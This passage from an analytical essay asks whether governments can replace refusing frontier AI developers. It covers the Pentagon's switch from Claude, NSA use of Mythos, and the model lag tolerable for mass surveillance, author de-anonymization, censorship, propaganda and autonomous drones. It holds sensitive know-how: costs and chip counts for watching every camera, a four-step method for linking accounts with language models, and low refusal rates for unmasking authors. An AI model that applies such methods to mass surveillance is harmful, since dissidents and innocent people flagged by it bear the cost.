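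The courts disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on procurement security, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating it as a national-security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). In late November Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic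 could let Claude back in, but the Pentagon had already installed the substitutes.

Anthropic had refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but was willing to keep supplying it for everything else. The Pentagon gave up Claude for all of its work, most of which Anthropic had never objected to, such as searching large datasets, writing software, analyzing intelligence and planning operations. The switch therefore tested whether other companies could take over that ordinary work. Nobody has shown publicly that the substitutes can carry out the two uses Anthropic refused, and their success at other work doesn't establish that they can.

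### What did users think of the substitutes?

Early reviews of the replacements were bad. A Reuters story carried by Air Force Times in March quoted staff, former officials and contractors who considered Claude better than the alternatives and didn't want to give it up. One IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These accounts agreed with the official who said in February that the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work.

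Inconsistent answers are a problem for an agency that has to rely on a single answer, but all chatbots vary their answers somewhat, and nobody published a count of how often Grok or Claude did so. The same contractor said that department IT staff had only just got military users comfortable with AI, so some of the resentment was probably about having to start again. Other complaints weren't about the quality of the substitutes. One official said that people were doing some of Claude's former data searches by hand in Microsoft Excel, which shows how much they lost without any model but very little about how they would have done with a slightly worse one.

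By September the official account was the reverse. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Sankar said the replacement had caused no operational impact. Both men had reasons to be positive. Michael was defending a decision he had helped bring about, and Sankar's company sells the ability to change models easily.

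Michael could still be right about ChatGPT even if OpenAI hadn't overtaken Anthropic. He was talking about *newer* versions of ChatGPT, and Maven's users were probably comparing them with a Claude model from the beginning of the year or earlier. At the pace of progress estimated from CAISI's scores, a model released six months later would have about seven times the odds of success on a given task. So users could easily prefer the substitute to the Claude they had lost, even if the Claude they would have had by September was better still. The Pentagon therefore seems to have made up its loss against the fixed baseline, but Michael's remark doesn't show whether it did so against the moving one.

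A proper comparison would give several current models the same work and hide their names from the people judging them. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the department was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified use in June. The department also ran a comparison with 25 expert users, but no results seem to be public, and 25 people could reveal only a large difference. If each expert picked a favorite out of two equally good models, one model would get 15 or more votes about 42% of the time by luck alone, and it would take 18 votes before luck became an unlikely explanation. Detailed notes on which tasks each model failed would be more useful than a vote.

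In Vincent's report, an official who pays for Claude at home said that 20 minutes there produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the setup for this twelvefold difference, so it doesn't measure the difference between the models. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, had no programming interface, and the official couldn't build agents on it or connect it to an inbox. Claude would have been just as limited under those restrictions. A government that gave a year-old model good tools might get more out of it than the Pentagon was getting from the newest ones.

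The defense analyst Lauren Kahn made the related point that the department wasn't using Claude for its most advanced abilities. If so, that explains both the March complaints and the later reports of a smooth change. Staff can prefer the best model, and notice when they lose it, even if any of the top four models could handle their work. The most likely exception is programming. Several people told Reuters that Pentagon developers widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a senior official said that losing it had frustrated them.

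### How long did the switch take?

Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from about three to 18 months. The President and the Pentagon allowed six months. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of a government contractor, gave the longest estimate, telling Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

Different parts of the work moved at different speeds:

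- Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" by September 10, according to Michael. If that means at least two months, the move took about four months or less from the March 6 order.
- About 90% of the classified work had moved by the same date, 188 days after the order and eight days after the deadline.
- Michael expected the rest to move by the end of September, which would make the total just under seven months. On October 11 Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude.
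- Contractors' software for weapons and command systems was slower. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, then told them a month later that they could leave everything in place for now. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, relayed this from the New York Times.

The six-month forecast was therefore nearly right for the Pentagon's own classified systems, and three months was slightly too short for Maven. Saunders was too pessimistic about these systems, perhaps because putting a new model inside an approved platform takes less work than approving a new system. He may still be right about weapons software, since a year from the order does not end until March 2027.

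Very little of the seven-month delay can have come from waiting for a better model. On Epoch AI's index in April, Google and OpenAI were level with Anthropic or ahead of it, so their models were already capable enough for almost any task Claude was doing in March.

Each replacement needed certification for classified networks, which only Claude had when the dispute began. Maven also used prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software around another model. Staff elsewhere stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) likewise attributed the expected delay more to retraining tools, rebuilding connections and revalidating systems than to buying a new product. Anthropic's rivals had also put less effort into placing engineers with the department,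 according to Michael, so they had less practice at this work. That may be all the official meant by "just behind".

Some people also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. The technical work therefore needed less than seven months. But the Pentagon had a head start that a government facing a surprise refusal might lack. It was already using three rival models on unclassified systems and negotiating to bring them onto classified ones.

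The Pentagon also kept Claude while it prepared the substitutes, and the military went on using it during the war with Iran, after the President's order. Most users had a working model throughout, except for the people searching data in Excel. If Anthropic had switched Claude off in March, the same seven months would have been far harder for the military. A developer can switch off a model it hosts itself, but may not be able to switch off one that already runs on a customer's classified network, so the harm from a sudden refusal depends partly on how the model is supplied.

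The next switch should be faster, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified systems and, according to Sankar, people building applications choose which model to use. Michael said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any single supplier might have fallen behind the frontier. The dispute with Anthropic has therefore made the Pentagon less vulnerable to another developer's refusal, unless all its suppliers refuse at once.

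Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of getting the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release. The target applies most naturally to updates from a supplier that is already connected, and replacing Claude took about seven times as long. If officials could also meet it for open-weight models, switching would take about a month, and most of the delay from a general refusal would come from the willing supplier's lag behind the frontier. But the target doesn't show that the department can deploy models that quickly in practice. The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil only around the end of August, and that was for unclassified work.

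### Why did the NSA use Anthropic's newest model?

In April, about six weeks after the designation, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wide release. One source said that other parts of the department were using it as well. The White House was trying to exclude Anthropic but was also discussing wider government use of Mythos with the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

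The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested it on Microsoft's, and later began exploring its use in offensive operations, according to a Financial Times report summarized in TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June, some of its analysts lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, because of export controls the administration had imposed on Anthropic, not because of the supply-chain designation. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) added that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. By August, according to Antipov's summary of the New York Times, the NSA had permission to use several versions experimentally and was checking American military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official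 said that giving up Mythos would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

A government that returns to a supplier it has banned presumably can't get something it wants elsewhere. The difficulty of switching explains why staff in other offices were reluctant to give up Claude, but it doesn't explain the NSA's use of Mythos. The model was new, so the NSA had no old workflows to protect, and the agency adopted it after the ban, despite some political damage. The simplest explanation is that Mythos was better at finding software flaws than anything the permitted suppliers offered that spring. Searching for flaws is also one of the tasks with the shortest tolerable lag.

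A chip shortage may instead explain the NSA's dependence on Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a New York Times report that the intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's newest chips, Grace Blackwell, which the current models of OpenAI and other companies need. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to Congress's agreement. If the shortage was the whole problem, rival models might have been good enough, but the NSA had nowhere to run them. Its dependence would then end when the new chips arrived, without any rival having to improve.

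The shortage probably explains the plan for classified networks better than it explains the first tests in April, when Anthropic was giving selected organizations access to a model known mainly for its hacking ability. The NSA may also want Mythos for reasons that don't require it to be the best. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency also had a leading role in the government's voluntary program for testing them. An agency that defends networks has to know what each model can do to them. Two equally good models may also find different flaws, so a second one is worth having even if it isn't better than the first.

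The NSA's behavior is good evidence that the permitted suppliers didn't fully replace Mythos in the spring and summer of 2026, but it doesn't show how far behind they were. The NSA would have acted the same way whether a rival was two months behind or ten, and might have done so even if the rival was level but needed different chips.

Hacking was not one of the two uses Anthropic had refused, either. In the NSA episode, the government missed a supplier it had cut off, and the effect on the refused uses was indirect. According to The Decoder, the contract the two sides were finalizing would bar the model from processing Americans' data and leave out the "any lawful use" language that had ended the earlier talks. If they signed it on those terms, Anthropic got a version of its surveillance limit from a government that had punished it for asking. A developer with a unique ability in a permitted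 task can use it to bargain over a refused one, and willing suppliers can't undo that bargain until they match the ability.

### What if every frontier developer had refused?

The Pentagon replaced Claude mainly with models that were also near the frontier, so their success doesn't show that a model six or twelve months behind would have been good enough.

Nemotron may be an exception. By Raschka's measure, every American open-weight model available in October was at least four months behind the frontier, so if the military was using Nemotron for serious work, a lag of that length was acceptable for some tasks. But Sankar didn't say what those tasks were, and an agency might choose a small open model for sorting documents just because it is cheap.

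The Pentagon's use of Claude allows a rough estimate of the tolerable lag. Anthropic announced its contract in July 2025, and Reuters reported that the military adopted Claude quickly. Any task Claude was already doing well that summer had a tolerable lag of at least eight months by March 2026. The best Chinese open-weight models were probably close enough to take over such work, but the Pentagon would have had strong reasons to avoid them. Its American fallback, gpt-oss-120b, was about 14 months behind and might well have fallen short. By December, the tolerable lag for the same tasks had grown to at least 17 months, and Amazon Ergo was only about six months behind. If every American developer had refused in March, the Pentagon might have lost some ordinary work for a while. In December, it could have kept nearly all the work it had been doing in mid-2025, once it had switched models. Workflows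 that staff built later with newer versions of Claude would have been harder to keep.

The estimate assumes that the Pentagon would have used an open-weight model only as a last resort, after the closed suppliers refused. A closed supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" for office work might still refuse the particular task for which the government wanted a replacement. OpenAI's contract addresses the same two uses that Anthropic refused, even if critics doubt that it restricts much. In the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, OpenAI bid only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, while xAI was the only frontier developer to bid for the full task, according to Axios. A senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned over the Pentagon agreement in March, and Google had abandoned an earlier military project in 2018 after its employees protested. The White House also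 wanted the NSA contract, which limits the use of Americans' data, to serve as a template for agreements with other companies.

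## Can surveillance, censorship and propaganda be run on year-old models?

The Pentagon's substitutes took over Claude's ordinary work, but Anthropic had refused other uses, including mass surveillance. Year-old models can probably do most of that too, because surveillance, like censorship, consists largely of easy steps repeated an enormous number of times. Newer models make fewer mistakes and are better at recognizing people from very little evidence. How much a government cares about the mistakes depends on what it does to the people it flags.

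### Which steps need a recent model?

To watch a whole population, a government has to collect data, transcribe recordings, identify the people in them, link each person's records, rank people by how suspicious they seem, and decide what to do about those at the top. The table shows roughly when software first did each step well enough to be useful.

| Step | First good enough | Tolerable lag in December 2026 |
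|---|---|---|
| Collect footage, messages and purchased records | No AI model needed | No limit |
| Transcribe clear speech | 2022 | About four years |
| Describe images | 2023 | About three years |
| Identify faces and number plates | Specialized software that predates chatbots | No limit |
| Link one person's accounts | Late 2025 at the latest | At least a year |
| Name the author of a single anonymous text | Autumn 2026, perhaps earlier, and only for people who write a lot online | Probably a few months |
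| Rank people | 2025 for crude lists | More than a year |
| Decide whom to act against | No model has shown that it can do this well | – |

These dates are judgments and depend on the material. OpenAI published the weights of its speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, so no developer can now withhold transcription of clear English. But years later, Israel's Unit 8200 found that commercial models were poor at spoken Arabic dialects. Ranking is the hardest step to assign a date to, because a list can look convincing even if it is mostly wrong.

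Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If a system misidentifies someone in a video, it adds the video to the wrong person's file, and the ranking is then wrong. If five steps in a row are each right 95% of the time, only 77% of cases finish without an error.

### What would it cost to watch every camera?

Dwarkesh Patel's essay on the Anthropic dispute includes an estimate of the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras and one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. A model reads each frame as 1,000 tokens, at $0.10 per million tokens:

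100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1 million ≈ $31 billion a year.

That is about $315 per camera. Each of the assumptions could be wrong by a lot.

*I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a legal brief that estimated there were about 70 million cameras in 2018. That number would cut the bill to $22 billion. Many cameras belong to shops and homeowners, and the government would need a way to get their footage, so it may be able to watch far fewer.

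A system that analyzes one frame every ten seconds would miss some people entirely, since somebody walking past a shop door may be in view for less time than that. It would also miss most brief events, such as one person handing something to another. One frame a second would catch far more, but it would cost $315 billion. Most frames from most cameras show nothing new, though, and a simple motion detector can skip them. If it skipped 19 frames out of 20, the cost would fall to $16 billion.

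A thousand tokens per frame is enough for a general description of a scene, though probably not for a distant face. Specialized face-recognition software could handle the faces more cheaply. Patel's figure also covers only reading the frame. Developers usually charge several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, so a 100-token description at four times the price per token would raise the bill by 40%, to $44 billion.

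Patel assumes a price of ten cents per million tokens, which is what a small, cheap model costs. With a model that cost 50 times as much, the bill would be $1.6 trillion. If prices keep falling by five to ten times a year, then after one year Patel's version would cost $3–6 billion.

A government also needs enough chips to run the model. Patel's system would process about 10 billion tokens every second. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need around 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed. That is about a quarter of the capacity of the world's largest data center. A model that used 100 billion parameters for each token would need 5 million H100s, more than any single site has.

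The estimate could therefore be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It still supports Patel's main point, because a rich government could afford to watch the cameras with a small model but not with the best one.

Volume favors models with older abilities because nearly all the frames are worthless, so the government wants the cheapest model that can describe a street. Small models that run on a consumer graphics card have taken up to a year to match the frontier. Even a government with full access to the newest models would therefore do most of the watching with abilities about a year old. A developer that refused to sell it a frontier model would be withholding something it didn't want for this step.

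The government might still want a better model for the few frames that matter. If the cheap model sends one frame in 10,000 to a model that costs 50 times as much per frame, the second model adds only 0.5% to the bill. Frontier developers have more effect by refusing at this stage, where the government can afford the best model and has a reason to use it.

### Linking accounts and naming authors

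A description of one frame reveals little about anybody, but surveillance becomes much more powerful when the government can connect a face, a phone and an anonymous account to the same person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and other direct identifiers, then tested how well language models could match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum.

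Their method has four steps:

1. A model summarizes what each person has revealed about themselves, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. A program turns the summaries into lists of numbers and picks the 100 most similar accounts.
3. A cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, selects the likeliest of the 100, and a more expensive one, GPT-5.2, checks that single match.
4. The system reports a match only if the second model is confident enough.

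With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. Matching by similarity alone found 4%, and an older method that didn't use language models found 0.1%. In another test, a web-searching agent given 338 Hacker News profiles named 67% of the people, and 90% of its answers were correct. Each search cost $1–4, so searching for 250 million people would cost between $250 million and $1 billion.

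These success rates probably overstate how well the system would work on people who are trying to hide. Everyone in the test had once linked the two accounts publicly, and every LinkedIn profile had a match to find. The system also found a smaller share of accounts when it had more candidates to search. At 90% precision, it found 68% among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate that it would find 27% among 100 million.

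Still, both of the models that chose and checked the matches were about a year old by December 2026. In mid-2026, CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, so a government could probably run something similar on downloaded models. Lermen and colleagues note that the models rely on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. The models mainly make the work cheaper, and a government needs that to apply it to everyone.

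Recent models can also identify a text's author from that text alone, which investigators mostly can't do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, giving models no web access, list of suspects or writing samples. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public. The last column shows how often, on more recent public texts, a model named the wrong person while reporting at least 80% confidence.

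| Model | Reviewers named correctly | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 5% | 5.1% |

The newest model, Fable 5.2, was also much better on Reddit comments. It identified the account behind 31% of them, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older. Among surveillance tasks, this is the clearest case where a short lag matters.

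The table exaggerates how far open-weight models lag, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small, cheap model and far from the best a government could download. In another part of the study, models had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and which came up with its ideas. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger open-weight model, got both right 63% of the time, well below Fable 5.2's 91% and only slightly above the 59% of GPT-5.2, a model about ten months older. If naming authors is similar, open-weight models lag on this kind of work by more than the three months or so that general indexes show.

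To identify who wrote a text, Fable 5.2 relies on having seen the person's other writing during training. It identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum in the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there in that time. Active users of programming forums were easy to recognize. A whistleblower who has never published anything would be much safer from this method, whichever model the government had.

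A government also has other ways to find an author. It can order a company to reveal who owns an account, or give a weaker model the writings of everyone who had access to a leaked document. The newest models would be most useful when the website is abroad and there are no obvious suspects.

For occasional use, the government might not need a willing supplier. Desai and colleagues found that the two Claude models refused under 2% of requests made through a programming interface, so a contractor with an ordinary account could have obtained most of the answers. Developers could make these answers harder to get. Fable 5.2, used through Anthropic's programming tool, gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments. Windows On Theory proposed that developers track mass collection, analysis and de-anonymization of personal data as a risk, as they do cyberattacks and bioweapons. Naming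 authors is a good candidate for such tracking because models are improving at it quickly.

### Screening files and censoring posts

The US government has used outdated models to screen its own contracts. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) wanted to cut spending at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 76,000 contracts. ProPublica reported that a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, finished the first version of an AI screening tool on his second day there. The tool used older OpenAI models that the department already had under contract, and it labeled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the government could cancel them.

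The tool made serious mistakes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department had canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list by the time of the report, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia said staff reviewed every contract before canceling it and corrected the tool's errors.

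A frontier model would probably have misread fewer contract values. But in a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica found problems that no model could have fixed. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The instructions told it to spare work that directly supported patient care but didn't explain what hospitals need to provide that care, so it flagged internet service as unnecessary. It found none of the details it was looking for in a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, but labeled the contract munchable anyway.

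The old models were good enough for an office that wanted a long list quickly. With the same instructions, the newest model would still have produced a bad list. The office would have been slow to notice, because in the instructions DOGE had tried to correct only past errors where the tool flagged too little.

Censorship is also mostly screening. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive content, such as complaints about rural poverty or corrupt officials. The latest entries dated from December 2024, so someone was building this system around models that are now at least two years behind the frontier. The leak didn't show who was using the system or how accurate it was.

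Old models are probably adequate censors, because a censor can describe the forbidden subjects in advance and check each post separately. If the model wrongly deletes a recipe or a football joke, the author is annoyed but the government loses almost nothing, so a cheap model can delete anything doubtful.

Censorship gets harder when people evade it with code words, irony or messages in pictures, which an old model may not understand. This raises the task threshold over time, as better defenses do in hacking, but much more slowly, because staff can add a new code word to the model's instructions the same day, and a phrase too obscure for the censor may also be too obscure to reach many readers.

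### Does propaganda need the newest models?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of several large experiments on how far a conversation with a chatbot changes people's political opinions. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and training, and the average combination of these moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale.

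| Change | Extra effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 points |

Training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, which on these figures would add only 1.1 points of persuasion. Better training matters more than added compute. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but the newer one, from March 2025, was much more persuasive after seven months of changes by OpenAI. Newer and larger models weren't reliably more persuasive, though. The March 2025 version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were both probably much larger.

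A propagandist can do some of this extra training without a frontier developer. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on more than 56,000 conversations. To do this without OpenAI, a government would have to collect similar data and train an open-weight model to choose the replies, which seems feasible in 2026.

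Some evidence suggests that a model's generation matters more than this. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On immigration, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the position it argued by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a campaign video. In an earlier study using Claude 3.5, AI and campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

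Their experiments don't show a clear difference between successive generations of models, however. Between August and November 2025 they replaced three of the four models with newer ones. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect went from 16 points to 17, GPT's from 12 to 15, and Gemini's stayed at 14. Grok's fell from 13 to 11 although it was the same model both times, so differences of a few points could easily have come from changes in the experiment. The comparison with advertisements is also skewed in AI's favor, since a seven-turn conversation takes more attention than a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

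In some cases, the instructions mattered more than the model's generation. Telling GPT-5 to focus on information cut its effect from 20 points to 11, while the same instructions helped Claude. A propagandist with an older model would therefore need to test what works for that model rather than just copy the 2025 advice to use more facts.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks. When the models had to write short messages at human speed, they made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Most of the models' advantage seems to come from producing many relevant claims quickly, which year-old models can do.

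In the same study, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a chatbot was making things up. So an older model may be just as good at propaganda as a newer one, even if it gets more facts wrong.

The effect also fades. It had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. If differences between models fade at the same rate, the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would shrink to about half a point. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these studies didn't test that. A government that can put its chatbot in front of people every day is likely to gain more from that access than from a slightly more persuasive model.

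### False alarms in a population of 250 million

The best argument that surveillance needs newer models is about errors. A model that is right 99% of the time can still be nearly useless when a government uses it to screen everyone. Suppose the government screens 250 million people, of whom 10,000 are real targets, and the system catches 90% of the targets. The number of targets and the catch rate are invented.

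| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are real targets | Staff-years to check everyone flagged, at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | 0.4% | 1,250 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 3.5% | 130 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 26% | 17 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, 99.6% of the people on the list are innocent. Lermen and colleagues similarly note that most guesses at linking accounts will be wrong if few of the people searched for have an account to find.

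Judging by CAISI's scale, cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% takes about seven months of frontier progress. A supplier seven months behind might therefore flag ten times as many innocent people as one at the frontier. This is only a rough guide, because some false alarms come from bad data, and even a better model can't always tell apart two people who share a name and a birthday.

Measurements by Desai and colleagues suggest that the choice of model can matter more than its age. When they asked models whether people or AI had written a set of texts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly labeled 14% of the fully human ones as AI prose. Kimi K3.1 Pro mislabeled 1.3%, and Qwen3.8 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, mislabeled 0.4%, the same as some of the best closed models. But Qwen also missed more of the AI texts. A government can nearly always reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, but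 a better model lets it reduce both.

It can also check the flagged people again. If the second check wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, an old model could cut 2.5 million false alarms to 25,000. In practice, both checks would often make the same mistake, especially if they used the same records. A second check works best with new evidence, such as travel records if the first check used messages.

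Old models also look more practical when judged by staffing than by the number of false alarms. A large security agency could find 1,250 people to spend an hour on each case. But if each case took a week to investigate, it would need about 50,000 people at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 5,000 at 0.1%. The better model's lower false-alarm rate therefore matters a lot when each check takes a long time, but very little when a clerk can clear somebody by glancing at a file.

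### What if the government doesn't mind false alarms?

A government that never has to prove its accusations can make do with a much older model. Without checking whether the model was right, it could delete the posts of everyone the model flags, refuse them passports or keep them out of public jobs.

Its list might still frighten people into obedience, even though nearly everyone on it is innocent, because people deciding whether to join a protest care about their own risk, not about what share of the list is guilty. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a dissident has a 90% chance of ending up on the list and somebody who stays quiet has a 1% chance, so dissent makes punishment 90 times as likely. A much worse system that caught half of the dissidents and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would still make it ten times as likely.

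The account-linking experiment suggests that the benefit of extra ability also depends on how many wrong matches the government will tolerate. When Lermen and colleagues accepted 10% wrong matches, GPT-5.2 found about 55% of the accounts whether it reasoned briefly or at length. When they accepted only 1%, longer reasoning raised the share from 36% to 45%.

But even a ruthless government has only so many police officers and prison cells, and if it wrongly punishes 2.5 million people, some of them will be its own officials, soldiers and supporters. The more severe the punishment, the more these mistakes harm the government. A system that is good enough for deleting posts or denying passports may therefore be too inaccurate for mass arrests.

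A government that wants to find a few particular people has the most to gain from a better model. If it is looking for the ten organizers of an underground network, a list of 2.5 million names barely helps, even if it doesn't care about the innocent people on the list. It has to find the organizers before they move or stop using their accounts, and a model that wrongly flags a tenth as many people leaves it with about a tenth as many to investigate.

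## Do autonomous weapons and military targeting need frontier models?

The other use that Anthropic refused was fully autonomous weapons. Arguments about "autonomous weapons" often mix up three kinds of software, which need very different models:

- Guidance and recognition software runs on the weapon itself. It steers the weapon and finds the target in the camera image.
- Target-nomination software runs at a headquarters. It searches intelligence data and suggests people or places to attack.
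- Planning software helps staff officers prepare operations, or advises commanders in a crisis. Large language models are most useful here.

Anthropic's refusal didn't extend to intelligence analysis or operational planning.

### Why drones carry small models

Most Ukrainian attack drones depend on a pilot who steers by radio, and jamming often breaks the connection as the drone nears its target. Developers therefore add a small computer that can finish the flight alone. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that one such device, the TFL-1, leads to two to five times as many successful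 missions and adds 10–20% to the price of a drone. Manufacturers have an interest in high numbers, but even the least favorable of these figures, twice the success rate for 20% more money, would cut the cost of each hit by 40%.

A frontier language model would not fit on a small drone. The 14 H100 chips needed to run Amazon Ergo draw nearly ten kilowatts at full load. Besides its battery and explosive charge, a small drone has room for a computer that uses a few dozen watts at most. The drone could send its video to a large model on the ground, but that would require a radio link, which jamming cuts.

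Small language models are too slow to guide a drone to its target. In *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three models with 3–4 billion parameters took 17 to 31 seconds per tactical decision on a gaming laptop. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover about 480 to 870 meters in that time, and the TFL-1 handles only the last 500 meters of the flight. Image-recognition software has to keep up with 30 or more frames a second.

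Specialized models can also be more accurate than general ones. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian defense ministry team found that small models, each trained on one type of footage, analyzed drone video much better than a single comprehensive model. Fine-tuning has brought gains on other narrow tasks too. Ukrainian engineers often start from open-source computer-vision software, which they can use without a frontier developer's help.

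Russia has used the same approach to remove the pilot altogether. On July 6, 2026, one of its drones killed three people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, says the drones in the attack had no antennas for contacting an operator. Investigators believe a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars, made the targeting decision. The operator had chosen the gas station, and the drone was supposed to find a propane tank there by itself. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

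Whether this drone was "fully" autonomous is debatable. A Ukrainian expert quoted in The San Juan Daily Star called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". But the drone could pick out a propane tank, so it seems to meet the Pentagon's definition, which requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

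Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* relays a drone maker's account of a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters attacked soldiers with no human control. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. If the account is true, software that could attack anybody in a given area existed more than two years ago. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the TFL-1, said in 2025 that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that mass deployment was "nowhere in sight".

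### What decided the error rate of a target list?

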